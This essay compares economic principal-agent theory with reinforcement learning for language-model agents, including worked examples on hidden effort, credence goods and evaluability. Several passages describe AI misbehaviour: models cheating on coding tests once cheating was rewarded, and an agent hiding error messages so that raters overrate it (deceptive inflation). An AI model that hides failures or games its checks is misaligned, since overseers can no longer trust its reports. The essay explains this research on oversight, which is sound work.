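# Hidden effort in economics and recorded but hard-to-judge behaviour in reinforcement learning

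## What the principal sees in economics and what the trainer sees in reinforcement learning

Principal-agent theory is the economics of delegation. One party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to act for her. Their interests differ because he has to do the work and she collects what it produces. For example, an owner hires a manager, an insurer covers a driver, or a landowner lets a field to a sharecropper. In the standard case, the principal cannot see how hard the agent works, only a result such as a profit or a harvest, which depends partly on his effort and partly on luck. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard.

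Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and reward. A learner, today often a large language model, attempts a task. A program or a judge scores the attempt, and an algorithm then adjusts the learner to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The trainer, who sets the score, has roughly the principal's role, so writers on AI have borrowed from economics. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explored the parallel with contracts that leave some contingencies unspecified. Economists built the theory around actions the principal cannot see, whereas a trainer usually has a full log of what the learner did. But the trainer may have no good way to tell whether a logged action was the right one.

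### Hidden effort

The usual starting point is *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979). An agent privately chooses an action *a*, which can be thought of as effort. The action and chance together determine a payoff *x*, and more effort makes high values of *x* more likely. The principal observes only *x*, so she can only pay the agent some function *s*(*x*), and she keeps *x* − *s*(*x*). The agent's utility is *U*(*s*(*x*)) − *V*(*a*), the value of the pay to him minus the burden of the effort.

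She chooses the payment rule that serves her best, subject to two constraints:

- Participation: the agent's expected utility, E[*U*(*s*(*x*))] − *V*(*a*), must reach the minimum he would accept.
- Incentive: the *a* she is counting on must be the action that maximises his expected utility once *s*(*x*) is in place.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) illustrates the incentive constraint with a small example. An agent can idle at no cost, which always yields 0. He can make a moderate effort at a cost of 1, which yields 1 or 7 with equal probability. Or he can work hard at a cost of 2, which yields 7 five times in six and 1 otherwise. A result of 1 suggests moderate effort but does not prove it. Suppose the principal pays 1 for a result of 1 and 3 for a result of 7. Moderate effort then leaves the agent 1 on average after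 costs and hard work leaves him only 2/3, so he chooses moderate effort. If she pays 3 for a result of 7 and nothing otherwise, both leave him ½, and by the usual convention he breaks the tie in her favour and works hard. She keeps 3.5 on average. If she could see and dictate his effort, she would pay him his cost of 2 and keep 4. The difference of ½ goes to the agent because his effort is hidden and, in this version of the model, payments cannot fall below zero.

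Some actions also cannot be induced by any payment based on results. Dütting and colleagues credit Hermalin and Katz with showing that this happens exactly when some mixture of other actions produces the same distribution of results at lower cost to the agent. The agent would then do better with the mixture under any such payment scheme.

All this changes if the principal observes *a* as well as *x*. She can then write what Holmström calls a forcing contract, which pays the agent the agreed sum if he took the specified action and penalises him if he did not. The incentive constraint drops out of her problem, and she reaches the first-best solution. Economists call the best she can do when effort is hidden the second-best solution.

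### The machine repairman

Holmström's worked example quantifies the difference. A repairman exerts effort *a*, and a machine then runs for a time *x* before it breaks down, where *x* is exponentially distributed with mean *a*. The machine earns one unit of money per unit of running time. The principal cares only about her expected money. The repairman gets utility 2√*w* from a payment *w* and loses *a*² from his effort. The multiplier λ on the participation constraint is the amount of money it costs the principal to give the repairman one more unit of utility. Holmström sets it at ½.

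When the principal can see the agent's effort, λ = ½ means she values a unit of his utility at half a unit of money. Raising his utility by one unit through pay costs her √*w*, so she raises pay until √*w* = ½, which gives *w* = ¼. An extra unit of effort brings in one unit of money and lowers his utility by 2*a*, which she values at *a*, so she asks for more effort until *a* = 1. The forcing contract therefore pays a flat ¼ for an effort of 1.

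With effort hidden, the flat ¼ is useless. It gives the repairman 1 − *a*², which is greatest when he does nothing, so pay has to rise with *x*. Holmström's general condition, applied to this principal, is

1/*U*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ · *f*ₐ(*x*,*a*)/*f*(*x*,*a*).

Here *f* is the probability density of the result and *f*ₐ is its rate of change with effort. Their ratio measures how strongly a given result points towards more effort or less. The second multiplier, μ, is the price of the incentive constraint. For the exponential distribution the ratio is (*x* − *a*)/*a*², which gives

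√*s*(*x*) = λ + μ(*x* − *a*)/*a*².

Under this rule, a repairman who chooses effort *a*′ has expected utility 2λ + 2μ(*a*′ − *a*)/*a*² − *a*′². This is greatest at *a*′ = *a* only if μ = *a*³. Expected pay is then λ² + *a*⁴. Maximising the principal's return plus λ times the repairman's utility gives 4*a*³ + 2λ*a* = 1. At λ = ½, the solution is *a* = ½ and the payment rule is *s*(*x*) = (*x*/2 + ¼)². The repairman's expected utility under that rule is *a*′ + ½ − *a*′², which is greatest at *a*′ = ½.

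So effort is 1 when the principal sees it and ½ when she does not. Holmström's welfare measure, her return plus λ times the repairman's utility, falls from 3/4 to 9/16 when she cannot see his effort. Both figures use the same λ, but his expected utility is 0 in the first case and 3/4 in the second. Holding his expected utility at 3/4 in both cases gives a cleaner comparison. Seeing his effort then raises that effort from 0.5 to about 0.76 and the principal's expected return from about 0.19 to about 0.32.

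The loss in this model arises only if the agent is risk-averse. A repairman indifferent to risk could pay a fixed fee, keep everything the machine earned, and choose the right effort with nobody watching.

### What an extra signal is worth

Most principals have something between a full view of the action and the bare result, such as a supervisor's impression or an accounting record. Holmström's main theorem covers this middle ground. Let *y* be any further signal that both parties observe. A contract that uses *y* can make both of them strictly better off exactly when *y* is informative about *a*, and *y* is uninformative when the joint density splits as

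*f*(*x*,*y*;*a*) = *g*(*x*,*y*) · *h*(*x*,*a*).

When it splits this way, *y* adds no information about effort beyond what *x* provides, so the principal loses nothing by ignoring *y*. Otherwise, she gains by using *y*, however noisy it is.

In his repairman example, the machine can also fail through a component the repairman does not control. If someone records which component broke, the best contract pays him more for the same running time when the fault lay outside his control. Direct supervision passes the test whenever what the supervisor observes depends at all on effort. If heavy penalties are possible and the check is precise, even a tiny chance of inspection secures the right action.

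The theorem assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect and use, and it does not establish how much the signal is worth. Holmström adds that an informative signal may not help if the parties have restricted themselves to simple contracts, such as those where pay is linear in the result. Still, the theorem supports a strong presumption in favour of using information about actions. A trainer with a complete log would seem to be in the best position the theory allows.

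### States, actions and rewards

The formal setting of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At step *t*, the learner is in a state *S*ₜ and takes an action *A*ₜ, in the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The learner then receives a reward that depends on both and moves to a new state. Its policy π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, sometimes with later rewards discounted. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

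For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The new state is the old text with the token added, so all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens. When the model works with tools, it is more convenient to count a whole search, command or file edit as one action. The record of one attempt, called a trajectory, is a sequence of observations, actions and rewards. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a web-shopping task, in which each observation is the current web page plus the instruction. Each action is a line of text that runs a search or clicks a button, and the site returns the next page.

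Policy-gradient methods, now the dominant family for language models, adjust the policy to raise the log-probability of each action in proportion to the return expected to follow it. The simplest version, REINFORCE, estimates this expected return using the return the trajectory actually received.

The reward can come from the result, in which case it is 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. It can also come from the steps, as when a second model trained on step-by-step labels scores each line of a proof. We can call these result reward and method reward. The formal definition allows both because the reward function *r*(*s*,*a*) takes the action as an argument, unlike Holmström's payment rule *s*(*x*).

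A short log shows what this permits. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, treats the logs of coding agents as searchable sequences of actions and lists rewards that a program could attach to them. Among them are +0.10 for running a test before the first edit, −0.05 for an edit with no earlier search or read, and −0.15 for five edits in a row. Here those rules, plus 1 for a patch that passes the hidden tests, are applied to an invented bug fix:

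| Step | Recorded action | Observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the function that parses dates | Two files | 0 |
| 2 | Read the first file | Source code | 0 |
| 3 | Run the existing tests | One failure | +0.10 |
| 4 | Edit the file | Saved | 0 |
| 5 | Run the tests again | All pass | 0 |
| 6 | Submit | Hidden tests pass | +1 |

The total is 1.10. A second run that opens with the same edit and submits immediately gets 0.95. The two runs delivered the same patch, so a principal limited to *s*(*x*) would have to pay them equally. The trainer can separate them with a few lines of code, and the check takes almost no compute, since Oderinwale's search tool needs about a millionth of a second per decision.

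Developers already train this way. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), a coding model gets a reward of 1 if its final patch passes every test and 0 otherwise. Each turn also carries penalties for tool errors and for responses longer than 2,048 tokens, with their combined effect capped at 0.25. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar mixture that deducts 0.1 if the model quits before making a minimum number of tool calls. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists repeated calls to the same tool within a turn among its penalised actions, and its rubric for whole trajectories covers runs that skip relevant existing tests after a fix. These are small forcing contracts, each tied to an action that a program can recognise in the log.

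### Where the comparison is loose

Two groups have formally combined the settings, and both had to add to ordinary reinforcement learning to do so. In *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) start from a standard decision process, give the agent his own cost function, and let the principal's payments depend only on the state that follows his action. The principal sees the action only after she has paid. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) build a similar model in which payments depend on outcomes. The hidden-action problem disappears if each outcome reveals the action behind it, which they treat as a special case. They also object that the usual practice of adjusting a learner's rewards gives its designer "unrealistic freedom of intervention". That criticism is fair when the learners belong to other people, but a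 company training its own model does have that freedom.

The learner also has no wage. A reward is a number that enters an update rule, and the learner need never receive it or want it. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that in policy-gradient methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and nothing guarantees that the trained system will come to care about reward itself. His example is a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin. Training reinforces the robot's habits of spotting and grabbing rubbish, but it has never reinforced thoughts of seizing the reward button. Turner grants that some learners could end up pursuing reward, and the matter is still in dispute. Mallen and Shlegeris observe in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that the competing predictions, including reward-seeking, all involve motivations that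 would lead to high-scoring behaviour in training. If so, good scores alone are not enough to tell which motivation a system has.

The learner also has no outside option. The participation constraint exists because Holmström's repairman can turn the job down. A model in training runs whenever the trainer runs it, so the constraint has no counterpart in reinforcement learning.

In the economic model, the agent's disutility of effort, *V*(*a*), is a given that the principal has to work around, whereas in reinforcement learning the trainer usually writes the corresponding term into the reward. The report on the language model *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a penalty on reasoning tokens that is heavy at low effort settings and shrinks exponentially as the setting rises. In a simplified analysis, the preferred length of reasoning then grows linearly with the setting. A model trained this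 way economises on reasoning because the reward penalises long reasoning.

The same applies to everything else the learner tends to do. Economists take the agent's preferences as given and ask how payment will affect his behaviour, whereas reward in training changes the dispositions themselves. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measured this on a benchmark of coding problems whose tests conflict with the task, so that a model can pass only by cheating. One model, which had earlier learned a set of assigned rules, cheated on 0.5% of problems after ordinary reinforcement learning on code and on 52% after training that rewarded cheating. A sister model, whose rules came with underlying values, cheated on 6.4% and 13% after the same two treatments. The same reward therefore had a much weaker effect on a model with a different history.

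One response to *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) was that the "contract" with an AI system is best read as a metaphor for setting its motives directly, which would also make the contract perfectly enforceable. This goes too far if Turner is even partly right, because the trainer sets the reward directly, but the motives result from the training updates.

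Moral hazard in the full economic sense returns when someone sells the trained model. A customer who sends medical records to an AI service for summarising cannot see whether the provider used its best model or a cheaper one. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, apply contract theory to this case, with payments that depend on the measured quality of the answer. They defend treating AI agents as if they maximised money, partly by arguing that an agent may take on its provider's goals. They also say that an agent's "utility" can be programmed or learned, and that its response to incentives depends on training. The theory fits the provider better than the learner because the provider has costs and revenues.

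### Which action to demand

None of these differences stops a trainer from using something like a forcing contract. The log records the action, the reward can depend on it, and the learner cannot refuse the terms. But Holmström's principal has an advantage that is implicit in the model. She knows how effort affects running time and how much the repairman dislikes effort, so she can calculate before he starts work that she should ask for *a* = 1. Carlier and Davidson point out that the vast majority of principal-agent models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. After a long search, which included asking contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

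That assumption fails for coding agents. Oderinwale compared ten of them, built on models that are now well behind the frontier, on a standard set of software repairs. Claude 4 solved 59% of its tasks, and 60% of its transitions between actions were from reading one file to reading another. Claude 3.7 solved 51% and stood out for creating a file and then running a test. DeepSeek-R1, running in different software, solved 47% and stood out for searching the repository and then creating a file. These habits are easy to see in the logs, but the comparison does not establish that any of them caused the successes. Oderinwale also writes out two opposite specifications for such agents, one test-driven and one patch-driven. A trainer could enforce either one exactly, but to choose between them would need to know beforehand which produces better repairs.

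## The difference between observing, verifying and evaluating an action

Economists described this difficulty forty years ago in other settings. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided principal-agent problems into two types. The first is hidden action, the moral hazard of Holmström's repairman. The second is hidden information, in which the agent acts on something he has observed and the principal has not. The principal may see the action clearly, but she "does not know whether it is the most appropriate one".

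In one of Arrow's examples, central planners can see how much a factory produces, but only its managers know how much it could produce. The managers have a reason to hide this, because a low target is easier to meet. Similarly, bidders for an oil lease who have drilled test wells know more about the oil than the government that sells the lease.

A coding agent's log fits Arrow's description of hidden information, since the trainer sees every edit but may not know whether it was the right one. Arrow's explanation, that the agent knows more because he observed something the principal did not, fits less well. The log gives the trainer nearly everything the learner observed, including each file it opened and each error message it received, though not the computation inside the model. She may still be unable to tell whether an edit was right, and the learner may have no better estimate than she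 does.

### Three conditions

Three definitions keep the possibilities apart:

- An action is **observed** if the principal's record shows which action the agent took.
- It is **verifiable** if she can prove it to a third party, such as a court, so that a contract can depend on it.
- It is **evaluable** if she can estimate from the record, accurately enough and at a bearable cost, how good the action was.

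The last definition depends on who is judging and for what purpose. A senior engineer may be able to evaluate a log that a novice cannot, and a team with the resources to evaluate fifty logs may not have enough to evaluate fifty thousand.

An action can be observed and evaluated without being verifiable. Suppose a shop owner watches her assistant insult a customer, with no camera or other witness present. She knows what he did and can judge it, but she could not prove he did it if he denied it.

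Car repairs show that an action can be verifiable without being evaluable. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of your car. The old part is evidence that he changed it, but an owner who knows nothing about cars still cannot tell whether it needed changing. Restorers of historic cars photograph their work step by step, which gives the customer something close to a trajectory, but a customer without that knowledge still cannot tell from the photographs whether the work was needed. Economists call such services credence goods, meaning that the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs.

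### When the record leaves out the circumstances

Let *V*(*a*,*s*) be the value to the principal of action *a* in circumstance *s*. She observes *a*. If she does not know *s*, her best estimate of the action's value is the average given the record, E[*V*(*a*,*s*) | record]. She can still evaluate the action without knowing *s* if its value is about the same in every circumstance she considers possible.

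Usually she also wants to know whether the agent should have done something else. For that she needs the shortfall from the best available action,

*L*(*a*,*s*) = max over *a*′ of *V*(*a*′,*s*) − *V*(*a*,*s*).

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model shows why the two quantities differ. A car has either a minor or a major fault. A cheap repair cures only the minor one, while an expensive repair cures both. Suppose a working car is worth 1,000 to its owner, a broken one is worth nothing, and the repairs cost 100 and 400. The net values are then:

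| | Minor fault | Major fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap repair | 900 | −100 |
| Expensive repair | 600 | 600 |

An owner who sees that she got the expensive repair knows it was worth 600 to her, whatever the fault, but she does not know whether the mechanic chose well. The expensive repair was the best choice if the fault was major, but fell 300 short of the best if it was minor. If a quarter of cars have the major fault, a mechanic who always does the expensive repair leaves his customers an average of 225 worse off than if he had made the best choice for each car.

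Waiting for the result does not help her much. The car runs in three of the four cases, including the one where the work was unnecessary, so the only mistake she can detect is a cheap repair on a major fault.

### When the record is complete but too hard to interpret

If *s* is in the record, the record determines *V*(*a*,*s*), but the principal may be unable to work it out. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. By the standard measure, Shannon's mutual information, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an interceptor who cannot decrypt them learns almost nothing.

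Their alternative measure depends on the observer. Let *X* be the record, *Y* what the principal wants to know, and *F* the set of prediction methods available to her. Each method *f* turns a record *x* into a probability for every possible answer *y*. Her remaining uncertainty is the expected error of the best method she has:

*H*_F(*Y*|*X*) = min over *f* in *F* of E[−log *f*[*x*](*y*)].

*H*_F(*Y*) is the same quantity when she has no record to go on. The usable information in the record is the difference,

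*I*_F(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_F(*Y*) − *H*_F(*Y*|*X*).

For a trainer, *X* is the log, *Y* is whether an action was good, and *F* contains the judges she can afford. Suppose half of all actions of some kind are good, and an observer with unlimited computation can tell which from the log. That observer gets one bit of information per action. A judge who is right 95% of the time, on good and bad actions alike, gets about 0.71 bits. One who is right 80% of the time gets about 0.28 bits, and one who does no better than chance gets none. An action is evaluable when the judges in *F* can get enough information about it for the trainer's purpose.

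These figures are averages, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates the theory and includes a measure for single cases, whose value can be negative. If the 80% judge gives a bad action an 80% chance of being good, it does about 1.3 bits worse on that action than if it had ignored the log and guessed 50%.

Under the data processing inequality, no computation on *X* can increase its Shannon information about *Y*. Computation can, however, increase usable information. Decrypting a message, for example, adds a great deal of usable information for a reader who could not have broken the code, even though it adds no Shannon information. The amount of usable information depends on the reader's abilities as well as on the record, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also stresses. A trainer can therefore sometimes make it possible to evaluate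 an action without logging anything more, for example by giving the judge more time or letting it run the code.

Xu and colleagues' method for estimating usable information requires a sample of records paired with the correct answers. A trainer can measure how well her judges do on actions whose merit she can establish another way, such as through an expensive expert review. If nobody can establish the merit of any action of that kind, usable information is still defined, but she cannot estimate it.

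### Verifiability when the trainer is also the judge

Verifiability matters in economics because contracts need enforcement. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list reasons economists have given for the gaps in real contracts: the parties cannot foresee everything, careful drafting costs money, and some matters are non-contractible, meaning "unobservable or, if observable, unverifiable by contract enforcers". They mention separately that people may be unable to evaluate the best action in every state. They treat this as a limit on human reasoning, one that would remain even if the court had perfect evidence.

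Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then match each reason for an incomplete contract with a reason for a faulty reward function. Limited foresight applies directly, since designers leave side effects out of the reward because they did not think of them. Reinforcement learning has no court, so the counterpart of non-contractibility is a reward that designers cannot implement because nobody has solved the learning problem it poses. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that the economics of strategic bargaining transfers as easily, since designers do not negotiate rewards with machines.

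Verifiability matters little in training because the trainer both decides the score and applies it. No court or other third party has to agree, and the learner cannot dispute the result. The trainer can also reward something she recognises but cannot define. Arrow notes that superiors judge executives, and professors judge students, "on criteria that could not have been stated in advance". An employee paid this way has to trust his boss to judge honestly and pay what she promised, whereas an update rule works with any score. But the trainer needs thousands of scores, so she has to turn her hunch into a procedure that other people or a model can apply. This makes the cost and consistency of evaluation important.

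Verifiability matters again when outsiders are involved. A regulator may want proof that a developer ran a safety test, and a customer may want proof of which model handled her records.

Verifying an action may do little for someone who cannot judge whether it was the right one. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, however, it can be enough. Suppose customers are all alike, can verify which of two repairs they received, and cannot leave once the mechanic has made his diagnosis. The mechanic then earns the most by charging the same markup over cost on both repairs. This leaves him nothing to gain from choosing the wrong one, and the model assumes that he is honest in that case. The theory also predicts that making sellers liable for the result would work just as well. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested both predictions in an experiment with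 936 participants. They found that liability had a crucial effect on efficiency and verifiability only a minor one. The experiment involved people trading for money, so it is only suggestive about training, but it is a reason not to assume that a better record of actions will be enough.

Some recent work on AI uses "verify" more broadly. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) begins with the economists' categories and separates non-verifiability, where a third party cannot confirm what both sides may have seen, from moral hazard, where the principal cannot observe whether the agent is serving her interests. When he applies the categories to AI, non-verifiability also covers a principal who cannot tell for herself whether an output meets the objective. He connects this with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI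 systems as they grow larger and more complex.

That broader sense includes evaluability, but using a single word obscures a practical difference. A principal who knows the answer but cannot prove it needs evidence that will convince others, such as a signed log. A signed log would not help her if she did not know the answer herself. LaCroix's AI version of moral hazard also includes cases where the agent has information the principal lacks, which Arrow would have classed as hidden information.

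### Four reasons why an observed action can be hard to evaluate

The simplest reason an observed action can be hard to evaluate is that the observer lacks expertise. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major surgical operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Surgeons may recommend fewer unnecessary operations to patients who can judge the recommendation. But physicians and their families may also be healthier or more wary of surgery, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to expertise.

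Even when every step is easy to judge, an expert trainer may not have time to judge them all. At one minute per step, a log of a thousand steps takes nearly 17 hours to read, and ten thousand such logs would take one reader more than 80 working years. Sampling would give the trainer a fair idea of the average quality but would leave most individual actions without a score.

Evidence about an action's value sometimes arrives late or never, because that value depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) gives two examples. Brakes work equally well whether the mechanic changed the shoes too early or on time, and a patient who did not need his appendix removed recovers like one who did. Bad results can also mislead. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that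 the dentist missed something. Waiting helps when an effect is merely slow, but it may never show a car owner what would have happened without the repair.

Finally, people may disagree about what counts as good. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. It knocks over a vase in its path because its reward includes no penalty for doing so. A human worker whose contract did not mention vases would walk round it, because she knows what other people would think of her if she broke it. They add that she may be unable to finish in time without breaking the vase, and that the boxes may contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need. The vase may also be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it would make them less likely to recover. An observer could know all this and still not know whether she should break it. LaCroix points out more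 generally that normative questions often have no single correct answer to check against.

These problems call for different remedies. An expert helps with the first, and more reading time helps with the second. Judging effects that depend on the alternative requires an experiment that tries the alternative. If the standard is in dispute, someone has to decide whose standard applies, and a more capable judge cannot settle that through greater accuracy alone.

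### A physician, a chess move and a long log

Arrow classed the physician as a case of hidden action, but his reason was the physician's "superior knowledge", which prevents the patient from checking whether the physician is as diligent as he could be. If the patient had a film of everything the physician did, she could see how long he spent looking at her scan, which would remove much of the uncertainty about his effort. But the film wouldn't help her judge whether she needed the operation he recommended. The physician's case therefore involves both of Arrow's problems, and the film addresses only one.

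It would also prove to a court that he operated. Negligence is harder to prove because it depends on what he ought to have done. Arrow observes that malpractice claims need very special evidence and do not cover ordinary shirking. He also notes that physicians' fees do not depend on results in practice, although the theory suggests they should.

Chess separates the two problems more clearly. Suppose an engine gives up a knight and none of the grandmasters watching can explain why. They can see the move, and they can prove from the score sheet that the engine made it. Nothing relevant is hidden, because the board and the record of the game contain the whole of *s*. But the grandmasters cannot calculate far enough to find *V*(*a*,*s*).

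Someone with a stronger engine may be able to evaluate the sacrifice. Another method is to play a thousand games from that position with the sacrifice and a thousand without it, and compare the results. Either method could show how good the move is without explaining why. Endgame tablebases, which list the outcome of perfect play for positions with seven or fewer pieces, evaluate moves with certainty. Some of the wins they contain take hundreds of moves and make no sense even to strong players. A judge can therefore score an action without understanding it, if the judge has another reliable way to compare it with the alternatives.

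A coding agent's thousand-step log can be evaluable on one question but not on another. The trainer observes every step, and a secure copy of the log would let her prove what the agent did. A short program can check whether the agent ran the tests before its first edit. Suppose, though, that at step 400 the agent rewrote a module when it could have patched one function. Whether that was wise depends on how the code is likely to develop, what the agent did in the next 600 steps, and how the patch would have turned out. Reviewers might also disagree about the value of tidier code.

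Unlike the patient, a trainer can get evidence about what would have happened under the alternative. If she saved the state of the software at step 400, she can restore it and run the learner again with the patch. A surgeon cannot undo an appendectomy to make the same comparison. The extra runs cost money, and a single pair of runs may differ by chance.

### Whether the distinction is only verbal

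A critic could say that all this merely renames hidden information. The value of an action is a fact, so if the principal does not know it, we could count it as part of *s*. Every action she cannot evaluate would then be an action with an unobserved circumstance, and Arrow's two types would be enough.

The critic is right about some of the cases. A competent owner who could see the old brake shoes would know whether they needed changing, so she lacks an ordinary observation. The objection also holds if everyone can compute without limit, as standard economic models implicitly assume. Usable information then equals Shannon information, and anyone who has the record already knows everything that follows from it.

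Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, show what changes when computing power is limited. In their model, a bank sells many securities, each backed by a pool of assets such as mortgages. Some classes of asset are worthless, and only the bank knows which. If the bank fills the pools at random, the worthless assets spread out and do little damage, but it can also concentrate them in some pools just enough to make those pools much more likely to fail. Every buyer can see which assets are in each pool and has the correct model of defaults.

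A buyer with unlimited computing power could detect the tampering. He does not know which classes are bad, but he can check every possible set of bad classes for suspicious concentration. If the pools pass, he can safely pay a good price. A real buyer cannot complete this search because it amounts to finding an unusually dense cluster hidden in a large random network, and Arora and colleagues rely on the conjecture that no fast algorithm can do that. In some versions of the model, buyers cannot prove the tampering even after they know which assets defaulted.

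Both buyers have the same documents, and neither knows which classes are bad. Only one of them can protect himself, so the difference between them cannot be a missing observation. The example would still hold if the conjecture were later disproved. If someone found a fast algorithm, the real buyer could use it to evaluate the securities from the documents he already has.

If the bank told the buyer whether it had rigged the pools, he would still have to trust its answer. Some computed answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the factors of 39,888,977 takes some work, but anyone can confirm 7,019 × 5,683 with one multiplication. Arora and colleagues report that computer scientists expect no such short proof that a hidden cluster is absent. An honest bank that filled its pools at random would therefore have no direct way to show it. Arora and colleagues do describe a different design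 of security that resists tampering in their simple model.

The critic also faces disputed standards. Two people can agree on every fact about the worker, the boxes and the vase and still disagree about whether she should have broken it, so adding to the record would not resolve their disagreement.

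## What the recorded trajectory leaves out

The chess example was tidy because the score sheet contains the whole game. A language-model agent leaves a less uniform record, made up of several layers, and each layer can omit something a trainer would want to know:

| Layer | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Each command and the text that came back | Effects that produced no text, such as a suppressed error |
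| Files changed | The difference between the software before and after | Files the agent created and deleted between two snapshots |
| Messages | What the agent told the user | Whether it was true |
| Written reasoning | Considerations the model put into words | Considerations that affected the answer without appearing in the text |
| Internal activations | The numbers the network computed at every step | What most of those numbers mean |

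The trainer can check the agent's messages against its recorded commands and their output. If the agent tells the user that all the tests pass, she can look for the command that ran them and read its output. She also controls the machine the agent works on, so she can take more frequent snapshots, save each command's exit code and record network traffic. She mostly misses what happens outside that machine. If the agent emails a supplier, the log contains the email but not what the supplier did about it.

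The trainer can see almost all of the learner's outward actions, and she can often capture the rest by logging more.

### Raters who see only part of the log

A complete log is of little use if the person scoring the attempt sees only part of it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare attempts, and the trainer fits a reward model to their choices, then trains the learner on that model's scores. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when the learner sees everything but the raters see only part.

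Let *G*(*s*) be the true return of a run *s*, and *O*(*s*) the part of it that the rater sees. The rater forms a belief about which run *s*′ lies behind the observation, and scores it by the expected return under that belief:

*G*_obs(*s*) = E[*G*(*s*′) | the rater's belief after seeing *O*(*s*)].

With enough comparisons, standard training favours the policy with the highest average *G*_obs, which is the one that looks best. The rater overestimates a run if *G*_obs is above *G* and underestimates it if *G*_obs is below. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

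- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better to the rater, and the average overestimation is larger.
- Overjustification: the policy is truly worse, and the average underestimation is smaller. The learner gives up real value to make a good impression.

They prove that if the best policy does not look best, and the best-looking policy is not best, then the best-looking policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the state of the world determines what the rater sees. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals the rater's average overestimation minus the rater's average underestimation. Moving from the best policy to the best-looking one improves the appearance and lowers the true value, so the gap grows, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall.

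In their example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. Installing the driver adds 1 to the reward. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also discard error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts a further 1. The rater sees only the output of the commands. If the output doesn't mention CUDA, the rater believes with probability *q* that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise that it stopped after the driver. A run with a hidden failure is worth −5 in total and a run that stops after the driver is worth 1, so the rater's expected reward for the run is 1 − 6*q*.

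| | Stop after the driver | Try CUDA, show errors | Try CUDA, hide errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works half the time, *q* = 0.5: true value | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| How it looks to the rater | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| CUDA works one time in ten, *q* = 0.9: true value | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| How it looks to the rater | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

When installing CUDA works half the time, the agent should try it and show any errors, but it looks better if it hides them, which is deceptive inflation. When the installation works only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the driver. But the suspicious rater assumes that missing output hides a failure, so the agent learns overjustification: it visibly attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing.

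Both failures disappear in this example if the rater sees the commands as well as their output, because the commands include the instruction to discard errors. The trainer's log would have contained that instruction. Lang and colleagues instead modelled the rater's beliefs during training. This produced the best policy in three of their four test cases, though they attribute one of those results to luck.

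Later work extended the argument beyond missing observations. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish a rater who lacks the full trajectory from one who has it but cannot judge it, such as someone who reads an attempted proof but cannot tell whether it is correct. *RLHS* (2025) adds raters who are uncertain about what will happen next. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, use "partial observability" even when the evaluator merely lacks the time or capacity to assess the full trajectory. Under the definitions in the previous section, that is a failure of evaluation, because the full record is available.

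Some later results do concern missing observations. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines a class of actions by an AI assistant that give the human a less informative signal than another available action would have. Missing observations can affect reward models as well as human raters. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that a model that reads only the current observation must give the same score to two situations that look alike now but differ in some hidden respect.

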